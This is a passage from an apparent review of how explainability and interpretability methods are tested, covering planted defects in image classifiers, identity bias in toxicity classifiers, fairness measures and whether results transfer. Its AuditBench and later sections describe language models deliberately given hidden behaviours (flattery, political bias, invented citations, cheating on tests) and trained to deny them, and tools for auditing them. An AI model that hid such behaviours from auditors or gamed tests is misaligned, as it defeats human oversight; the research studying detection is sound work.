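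A good test also includes sound models, because people who suspect every model would get a perfect score on a test with only defective ones. Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 models are defective. If its engineers use explanations and suspect 8 of the defective models but also 18 of the 90 sound ones, only 8 of the 26 models they suspect are defective.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known planted defect comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to label snowy pictures "wolf".

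In a test of LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches of each photograph that had most influenced the classifier's prediction.

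| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since 13 more students noticed the snow after seeing them. But 12 had already noticed it from the two mistakes alone. The same students answered both times, and no control group answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether LIME would have made the students suspicious of one.

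Reliance on snow is also an easy defect to discover, because snow covers a large, visible part of the picture, and people have a word for it and know that it isn't part of a wolf.

### Bugs in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a wider range of defects. They sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs the model receives in use. They planted four bugs and examined the maps that feature-attribution methods produced for each.

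| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the maps looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods gave weight to the background |
| Mislabelled training images | Flipped 10% of the labels | An image had a similar map whether its label was right or wrong |
| Reset parameters | Replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer | Guided backpropagation and related methods hardly changed |
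| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or general photographs | Some maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

The attribution methods did best on the spurious correlation. The network had learned it, because it sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which a random pattern scored almost zero. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.08.

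All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map. This is weaker evidence because the researchers built that map partly from each method's own output for the background without the animal, so a method could score well by being consistent.

The failure on mislabelled images matters for debugging data. If the map for a dog looks much the same whether the training set labelled it a dog or a bird, an engineer can't use the map to find the wrong label.

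The paper also reported a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model with the spurious correlation, they were 2, 2 and 3, so the median fell with the first two methods but not with integrated gradients.

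Most testers who saw the spurious model said the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the models with the other bugs much more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people had relied on the predictions rather than the maps. They also suggest that using dog breeds may have encouraged this, since many people can see that a poodle isn't a beagle. Testers who couldn't judge the predictions might have paid more attention to the maps, though they would also have had less idea of what a good map should highlight.

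People who are looking for bugs and have better tools can do more. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an interactive program with several kinds of explanation for a bird classifier. They could look at heat maps for single photographs and search for general patterns, such as how often the model recognised a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it was sitting on. Two-thirds of them correctly identified bugs. Others misread the explanations and identified the wrong bugs, which the paper attributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. The two studies differ in participants, tools and instructions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the better result.

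### Defects that nobody suspects

Discovering unknown problems is harder than these experiments make it seem. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, point out that most explanations of text classifiers are local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. Users have to decide which biases to look for before they choose texts to explain, so local explanations are much less useful for finding unknown biases.

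People may also see evidence of a bias and fail to recognise it. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a hate speech classifier that is biased against a dialect because it flags slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. If an explanation highlighted the slur, a user who didn't know about the reclaimed use would see it as a good reason to flag the text.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested this harder task in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They planted signals in image data and compared explanations from models that had learned the signals with explanations from models that had not. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues inferred from this work that people may struggle to find a spurious signal they don't already know about. They then asked whether the explanations lacked the necessary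 information or people failed to see it.

To find out, they replaced the person with a second model. They planted three signals in simple pictures of shapes: a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to recognise defective networks from their explanations, using 70 networks of each type, and tested it on the remaining 60. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy reliably above 0.5 means the explanations contain some information about the defect.

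Accuracy was above 50% for all three kinds of explanation tested: heat maps from integrated gradients, lists of influential training images, and concepts extracted from the network's activations. On the more colourful of the two datasets, the classifier often identified defective networks from heat maps with 100% accuracy. It also did better than chance on heat maps of pictures that didn't contain the signal and belonged to a class that had never been paired with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would have alerted a person.

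This result doesn't give an engineer a way to detect defects. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the defect it was tested on, so the defect was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it in words. An engineer with one suspect network has no such collection, and if she did, she would already know about the defect. The experiment also had no human participants, so the claim that people can't see the information rests on the researchers' own inspection. It does show that heat maps can differ systematically between sound and defective networks without helping the person reading them. Audits of language models with hidden behaviours test discovery more realistically, since the auditors don't know what they are looking for.

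### Identity words in hate speech detection

The most thorough test of explanations for social bias concerns classifiers that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. These classifiers are known to flag harmless comments just because they mention a particular group. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether feature attributions can identify which individual predictions this bias affects. They used two collections of comments that mentioned a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs or insulting references to a group, since those can be good evidence of toxicity.

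The researchers tested two kinds of language model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, encoder models that read a whole text at once, to label comments. They simply asked three decoder models, which generate text one piece at a time, whether a comment was toxic. These were a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion.

To measure bias in a single prediction, they swapped the identity words and ran the model again. If *f(x)* is the probability that the model gives to its own answer for comment *x*, the individual unfairness score is

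IU(*x*) = | *f(x)* − average of *f(x′)* | , where the average covers the versions *x′* that name the other groups

Suppose a model labels a comment about Muslims as toxic with a probability of 0.80. If the same comment were about Christians, the probability would be 0.60, and if it were about Jews, 0.64. The comment's unfairness score is the first probability minus the average of the other two, or 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18. The model labels the comment toxic in all three cases, but with a higher probability when it mentions Muslims.

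Averaging can hide some bias. If the two swapped versions had given 0.95 and 0.65, their average would have been 0.80 and the score would have been zero, even though each swap moved the probability by 0.15. This can't happen when there are only two groups, as with race and gender here.

The researchers then computed attributions with 16 variants of common methods. For each comment, they took the identity word with the largest attribution in either direction and used its value to measure how much the model relied on identity. If explanations can identify biased predictions, this reliance should be high where the unfairness score is high. They compared the two using Pearson's correlation, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. They calculated it separately for each group and each predicted label, ignored the sign, and averaged the results.

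The table gives some of these averages for race in the larger collection of comments. The last column shows a faithfulness score, which measures how far the model's probability falls when the highest-ranked words are masked. Occlusion masks each word in turn and records the change in output.

| Variant | Match with unfairness, BERT | Match with unfairness, Qwen (4 billion) | Faithfulness score, BERT |
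|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 |
| Integrated gradients, size | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 |
| Gradient, size | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 |

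The best variants detect bias. A correlation of 0.66 means that reliance on identity words accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness. On the Qwen model, the best correlation was only 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation.

Two variants of one method can give very different results. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and gradient methods give a score to every number in the list. To combine these into one score for the word, the "mean" variants average them, and the "size" variants take the square root of the sum of their squares. If the scores for a word were +3, −3, +4 and −4, their mean would be 0, as if the word had no effect, but their size would be about 7.1. The gradient by size was useful on both models, while the gradient by mean was almost worthless. Wang and colleagues think the mean does badly because it depends on getting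 the direction of each contribution right. A user who chose the gradient method from a software menu might never notice which variant the software used by default.

### Why faithfulness scores did not predict success

DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through a network's layers, had the best faithfulness scores on BERT but detected bias only moderately well. Occlusion, with the signs of its scores ignored, was the best detector on BERT, although it scored among the lowest on one faithfulness measure. Across all the variants, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness and bias detection, and they advise against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for fairness work.

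The two occlusion variants contain the same numbers, except that one drops the minus signs, so this result doesn't mean that a false explanation is as good as a true one. Their faithfulness scores differ so much because the test masks the words at the top of the ranking. Without the signs, words that counted against the model's answer can reach the top, and masking them doesn't lower the probability of that answer. For detecting bias, the size of an identity word's influence matters more than its direction.

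The paper gives two other reasons. First, a faithfulness test depends on the ranking of every word in the comment, whereas the bias test uses only the identity words. Second, a faithfulness test masks words, while the unfairness score comes from replacing one group with another. A method might be right about the effect of masking "Muslim" but wrong about the effect of replacing it with "Christian".

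### How far the detection result can be trusted

Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test under several other conditions. Occlusion and the size variants also did well on 1,000 tweets that two of the decoder models sorted by sentiment. (The paper's text describes these tweets as related to gender, but the results caption refers to race.) Occlusion also worked on two more language models that developers had not trained to follow human values. Replacing the 222 identity words for each gender with five pronouns hardly reduced detection.

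Wang and colleagues excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the predictions then depended mainly on the written reasoning rather than on the comment. The results may therefore not apply to the many newer language models that work this way.

In another comparison, the researchers flagged the half of the Qwen model's 4,000 predictions about race with the highest reliance, as measured by gradient size. The average unfairness score was 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other, so the flagged half held about 98% of the measured unfairness. When they asked the same Qwen model whether bias had influenced its predictions, its answer was yes for only 86 of the 4,000, and those 86 were fairer than average. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, judged the predictions better than Qwen did, but still did worse than the attributions.

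The model's confidence may account for part of that split. When a model gives an answer a probability close to one, changing a single word usually has little effect on that probability. The unfairness score will then be small, and attributions based on the probability will tend to be small for every word. Ranking predictions by attribution could therefore partly amount to ranking them by uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that raw attributions worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They report no comparison with simply flagging the model's least confident predictions.

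Swapping identity words can give the same information with less computation. Attributions could flag biased predictions only because the researchers already had a list of identity words, and they could use that list to swap the words and measure the unfairness directly. For race, this takes one extra run of the model per comment. Occlusion needs a run for every word, and took 4.2 seconds per comment on the Qwen model. Attributions are more useful where a swap makes no sense. For example, changing a single word can't sensibly turn a comment about fasting during Ramadan into one about Christians, but an attribution method can still score the word "Muslim" in it.

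In a small study, annotators saw explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the unfairness scores when the explanations came from unsigned occlusion, and 0.40 when they came from attention. The correlation was only 0.12 for the magnitude variant of gradient-times-input, which had worked well in the automatic test, although annotators rated its explanations the easiest to interpret.

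### Choosing the fairer model

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations can help select the fairest model. If high reliance on identity words marks a biased prediction, the model with the lowest average reliance should be the fairest. They compared seven versions of each encoder model, one ordinary and six trained with different methods for reducing bias, and four prompts for each decoder model. Using a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, they ranked the versions or prompts by average reliance on identity words, then checked the ranking against average unfairness scores on separate test comments.

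No attribution method was consistently as good as calculating the unfairness score on the validation set. For the decoder models, this score ranked all the versions correctly and was also better for identifying the fairest one. It usually takes less computation too, so there was no reason to use explanations instead.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how attributions behave. Reliance scores from one model can be compared with each other because the same network produced them, but a score of 0.2 in one model and 0.1 in another may not mean that the second responds half as strongly to a change of group. An engineer can therefore use attributions to decide which of a model's predictions to check first, but shouldn't report a lower average reliance score as evidence that a new version is fairer.

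The original LIME paper reported a more encouraging result for choosing between models, though the defect was a spurious correlation and not a social bias. People without training in machine learning usually picked the better of two text classifiers after comparing their explanations. The worse classifier was more accurate on held-out posts, because those posts contained the same misleading words as the training data, but participants could recognise that these words had nothing to do with the topic. Explanations could add little in the hate speech experiment, because the researchers directly measured the property they wanted to predict.

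### A model can ignore a protected attribute and still be unfair

A model's outcomes can be very unequal across ethnic groups even when an attribution method correctly shows that the model doesn't use ethnic group. In the postcode example from the previous section, a model that refuses everyone in the north doesn't use ethnic group, but it refuses 3 of the 60 applicants in group A and 37 of the 40 in group B. Postcode acts as a proxy, a feature that carries much of the same information as the protected attribute.

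Groups can also have different error rates without any obvious proxy. For example, a classifier might flag only comments that contain certain well-known insults. If those insults appear in 80 of 100 hateful comments about one group and 60 of 100 about another, the classifier misses 20% of the abuse aimed at the first group and 40% of the abuse aimed at the second. Swapping the names of the groups doesn't change the classifier's output, so every comment has an unfairness score of zero.

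Wang and colleagues found a similar result with a method of reducing bias that adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. On BERT, this lowered the average unfairness score for race from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap between the two groups' false-positive rates (the share of harmless comments that the model flags) grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap between their false-negative rates (the share of toxic comments that it misses) from 10.0 to 18.5 points. An auditor who looked only at the model's dependence on identity words would have seen the improvement but not the wider gaps in error rates.

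Training a model directly to have low attributions for identity words also had mixed effects. The researchers chose a separate version of the model for each fairness measure. With integrated gradients, the version of BERT chosen for a small gap in false-negative rates had a smaller gap than the ordinary model, 2.1 points compared with 8.9. But the version chosen for a small gap in false-positive rates had a larger gap than the ordinary model, 3.3 points compared with 1.0.

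Balkır and colleagues explain why explanations and fairness measures can disagree in this way. Most fairness measures concern outcomes, such as how often each group is approved or how often the model is wrong about its members. People who use explanations to look for bias are usually concerned with whether the model reaches its decisions in an acceptable way, but in practice they tend to check only whether it uses words or features explicitly linked to a protected group. At best, this leads to models that ignore such features, an approach called "fairness through unawareness" that researchers have long criticised. Developers can also make a biased model produce explanations that hide its use of a protected attribute.

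Wang and colleagues tested whether training a model to have low attributions would hide the remaining bias. Occlusion and most of the size variants could still identify biased predictions in these models, but attention became much less reliable, especially when the researchers had used it in the training. A bank that trains a model against one kind of explanation should therefore audit it with another and also measure outcomes.

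### What an explanation adds to measuring outcomes

The simplest way to test for a suspected social bias is to compare outcomes by group. A bank that refused loans to everyone in the north would see the gap at once, without any explanation of the model's decisions.

Measuring outcomes is also difficult, because the bank has to know who belongs to which group. Balkır and colleagues note that this information is often missing for text, and that guessing people's social attributes from what they write raises concerns about privacy and consent. Researchers therefore study texts about a group more often than texts by its members.

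The measurement also needs enough cases. When Wang and colleagues tried to predict which model would have the smallest gaps in accuracy or error rates between groups, neither the gaps on the validation set nor the explanations predicted this better than chance. Sampling noise is a likely reason. If each group has 50 toxic comments and the model misses 30% of them, the measured difference in miss rates between two equally treated groups will typically vary by about 9 percentage points.

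Someone must also choose which outcomes to compare between groups. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from one group would repay a loan and 50 of 100 from another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly has an error rate of zero for both groups, but it approves 80% of the first and 50% of the second. To equalize approval rates, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. Measures of fairness therefore lack an agreed criterion, as explanations do.

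An explanation is most useful when the bank already knows a gap exists and wants to find its cause. If attributions point to postcode, an engineer can shuffle the postcodes, rerun the model, and see whether the gap closes. If it does, she knows which input to investigate.

Explanations can also reveal unequal treatment that hasn't yet affected any decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it gives one more credit for income and penalises the other more for debt. Suppose everyone starts at 50 points and needs 40 for approval. The first applicant gains 30 for income and loses 10 for debt, ending with 70. The second gains 20 and loses 20, ending with 50. The approval rates are equal, but if both applicants' debts and the penalties for them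 doubled, the first would still be approved with 60 points and the second would be rejected with 30.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. If they are right, a bank can't use attributions that show no bias as proof that its model treats two groups of applicants alike, but it can still investigate attributions that suggest bias. For example, if debt appears to count twice as heavily against one group, the bank can change only the group and the debt on an application and compare the model's scores.

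## Whether a result carries over to other models, tasks and defects

A method that exposed a bias in a bank's personal-loan model may also work on its mortgage model, depending on how the two cases differ. Generalisability is whether a method still works, or a finding made with it still holds, when something changes, and at least seven things can change.

| What changes | The bank's question |
|---|---|
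| Input | Does an explanation of one refusal also hold for the next applicant? |
| Data set | Does the method still work on records from another country? |
| Training run | If the bank trains the same model again from different random starting values, does it get the same explanation? |
| Architecture | Does a method that worked on a random forest work on a neural network? |
| Task | Does a method that worked for loans work for fraud? |
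| Kind of defect | Does a method that exposed a bias also expose a corrupted column? |
| User | Does a method that helped a data scientist help a loan officer? |

### Untested methods and failed methods

The fourth premise of the complaint against ad hoc methods is that success in one case gives little reason to expect success in the next. Critics who say this often fail to distinguish methods that failed elsewhere from methods that nobody tried elsewhere.

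Suppose a bank's engineers plant a defect in each of 20 personal-loan models and find 16 of the defects with a certain method. If they find only 4 of 20 in mortgage models, the method has failed to transfer. If nobody has tried it on mortgage models, the bank should probably expect a success rate somewhat below 80%, but it has no evidence for a rate as low as 20%. The husky test of LIME used only one classifier, one defect and one group of students, so it is weak evidence about other cases, but it is not evidence that LIME fails in them. The hate speech study went further by repeating its test on tweets and on other language models.

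A method can also transfer when a finding does not. Suppose attribution shows that the personal-loan model penalises northern postcodes. The finding transfers if the mortgage model penalises them too. The method transfers if it correctly shows what the mortgage model relies on, even if that has nothing to do with postcodes. A bank debugging one model needs only the method to transfer, while a scientist who wants to make general claims about language models needs the findings to transfer as well.

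### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether methods transfer. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and measured how often an auditor found them with different tools. One copy flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

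The researchers made four versions of each model, 56 in all. They planted the behaviour by training the models on either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 made-up documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour when questioned, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and a second language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

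Seven of the tools were black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. With one, for example, the agent has the model continue raw text instead of answering in a chat. Three of these also had a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes a varied set of prompts and returns all the results to the agent.

The other five were white-box tools, which use the model's activations. They were a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering vector, a "logit lens" that translates intermediate activations into predicted words, and an "activation oracle", which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

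| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
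| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool, scaffolded text continuation, found the behaviour in 58.0% of audits overall, but it worked much better on models trained on documents than on those trained on conversations. For document-trained models, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits after the milder resistance training and 82.6% after the stronger. Its average for conversation-trained models must therefore have been only about 31%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits document-trained models because they were trained to continue text.

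How much the white-box tools helped also depended on how the models were trained. With the milder resistance training, average success on document-trained models rose from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9% with a white-box tool, while on conversation-trained models it barely changed, from 33.5% to 34.4%. With the stronger resistance training, white-box tools did worse than plain chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

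These averages include honesty steering, which lowered scores on every group. On the group with the best results, honesty steering scored 11 points below plain chat. The other four white-box tools must therefore have averaged about 51% there, 11 points above plain chat. Most of that gain came from activation oracles and a second kind of steering. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any group.

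This is an unusually clear failure to transfer, because the behaviours, original model, auditor and tools stayed the same and only the training changed. The losses of three or four points could be chance, since each group provides only 224 audits with plain chat. The swing of about ten points between the two sets of document-trained models is less likely to be chance. The researchers may have contributed to that swing, because they refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder resistance training, and the tools may suit those models best.

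The result also weakens the link between the third and fourth premises, because sharing a criterion of success didn't ensure that results carried over. Every audit was judged by whether the agent named the planted behaviour, which made it possible to see that the white-box tools' success didn't carry over from one kind of training to another.

A tool's usefulness also depended on the kind of defect. One model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The agent rarely found this through plain chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with milder resistance training.

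Petri's summaries raised detections from 17 to 41 out of 64 audits for a model that defers to users who are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for a model that withholds information to protect animals. An auditor who tested Petri on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### When a tool has the evidence and the auditor misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked their tools without an agent, by judging whether the outputs contained information about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

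One problem is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could use plain text continuation, it never tried it. When agents could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the helper model does this work for them.

A tool can also distract the agents using it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

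Investigators can have evidence of a behaviour and still not form a hypothesis about it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents investigating the model responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Similarly, heat maps of defective image classifiers contained information that a trained classifier could use but the researchers couldn't see.

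The sparse autoencoder could help when its clues were easier to follow. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, features about AI governance and criticism of government led agents to ask about specific laws. On the document-trained version with milder resistance training, agents using the sparse autoencoder found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 with plain chat. But they found it in 14 of 16 with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

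This gap affects whether results carry over, because it makes success depend on the user as well as the tool. A more capable agent might follow the clue about programming formats, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to depend less on scaffolding. Their results come from a single AI auditor, so they don't show how a human engineer would do with the same tools. The researchers cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model.

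The scoring was also generous, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model had a defect to find. A bank whose auditor gave it ten suspected defects, at most one of them real, would have to work out whether any was real and, if so, which one.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. The models in AuditBench learned theirs through narrow additional training, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. Behaviours that emerge from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

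In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They gave language models thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. An investigating agent picked out surprising behaviours and looked for their causes by editing the prompts and sampling again.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers named "max" and "min", multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. The names had misled the model, since the error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the numbers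 "a" and "b".

Each such experiment gave the researchers a claim with a known answer, namely that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. Filtering out vague, confounded and irreproducible cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

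A good explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the others it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

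None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Gemma, adding a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was similar when the researchers replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when they had another model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

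The predictor used what the tools reported. Some outputs corrected its answer, but about as many led it towards a wrong answer or left out information it needed. The outputs usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had the cause stated explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output.

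Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why such tools had done better on planted behaviours. Narrow training often leaves a concept active in the model that has nothing to do with the current prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case nothing is out of place, because the words "max" and "min" are in the prompt, and the auditor has to determine whether they caused the error. Karvonen and colleagues therefore doubt that success on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones.

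The doubt is reasonable, but the experiment differs from AuditBench in both the origin of the behaviour and the task, so the difference in task could account for some or all of the result. Auditors in AuditBench had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the predictor here already knew the behaviour and had to judge one proposed cause. The contrast is also smaller than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They count AuditBench among the settings where such tools gave a clear benefit, but the white-box tools there helped mainly on one of four groups of models.

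Defenders of these tools can reply that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older versions of Claude without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. Both models named the published cause of each behaviour within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tool may therefore have added less in those cases than it seemed to, although the researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made guessing easier.

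Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool to predict the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues discuss this limitation at length and defend the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Users have less reason to rely on a tool for such questions if it can't help where the answer is known. But this argument also assumes that results transfer from questions about prompts to questions about a model's unstated reasoning.

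One method in the same paper did carry over. The researchers trained two language models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved on conversations of a kind not in the training data, and on a separate test of predicting whether removing a hint would change the model's answer. Training on varied natural cases may have helped. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier method that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set. In a further check with two small models, a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the improvement probably didn't come from special access to the model's own workings.

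### When two models share a mechanism

Findings raise a difficulty that methods don't, since researchers first have to decide what makes circuits in two models "the same". Component numbers are no help, but Trott suggests five ways in which two circuits can correspond:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job.
- Positional: they sit at a similar depth in the network.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
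- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way.
- Configurational: their parameters or activations form a similar geometric pattern.

Trott regards only the first as strictly necessary, but each further match gives more reason to expect the rest of a finding to carry over. Induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern, match across models in several ways. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and stages of training, and always working with another component that tracks the previous token.

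To test two of the five, Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token. An attention head is a component that decides how much weight to give each earlier position in a text. If *A*_h(*i*, *j*) is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j* when processing token *i*, its score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

*R*_h = [*A*_h(2, 1) + *A*_h(3, 2) + … + *A*_h(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

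A head that gave the previous token weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence would score 0.8.

Trott computed these scores for Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released versions trained from different random starting values, called seeds. The study covered nine seeds for each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 stages of training.

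In all four model sizes, a strong previous-token head appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens of text. One curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and reached higher scores.

The head's location was less consistent. Among the smallest models, it appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across sizes it showed only a weak tendency towards the middle layers. A researcher who found such a head in one Pythia model could therefore predict when another model would develop one, but not its exact location.

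The evidence for consistent timing is good but somewhat overstates the consistency, because any two curves that start near zero, rise and level off will resemble each other, even if one rises later. The narrow range of starting points is more informative. The models also shared an architecture and training data, and tracking the previous token is about the simplest useful thing a language model can learn. Trott accepts this and presents the study as an easy case in which results ought to generalise. The study measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't show that they serve the same function in every model.

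Trott considers the objection that nobody will need to generalise once software can find the circuits in each new model automatically. He replies that researchers would still need terms to describe how thousands of circuits resemble each other. This is a good answer for a scientist, but a bank could run the software on its own model. The bank would then depend on the software working on all models, so the method would have to carry over even if the findings did not.

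### One task, several circuits

A finding may not carry over even within a single model. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) complains that most mechanistic interpretability work relies on "ad hoc" interpretations tailored to one task and one model, and proposes measuring whether a model uses the same circuit throughout a task.

The method treats a network as a graph whose edges carry information between components. For each edge *e*, it measures how much a performance score *L* changes when the researcher disables that edge:

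*c(e)* = average over the task's examples of [ *L*(model without *e*) − *L*(model) ]

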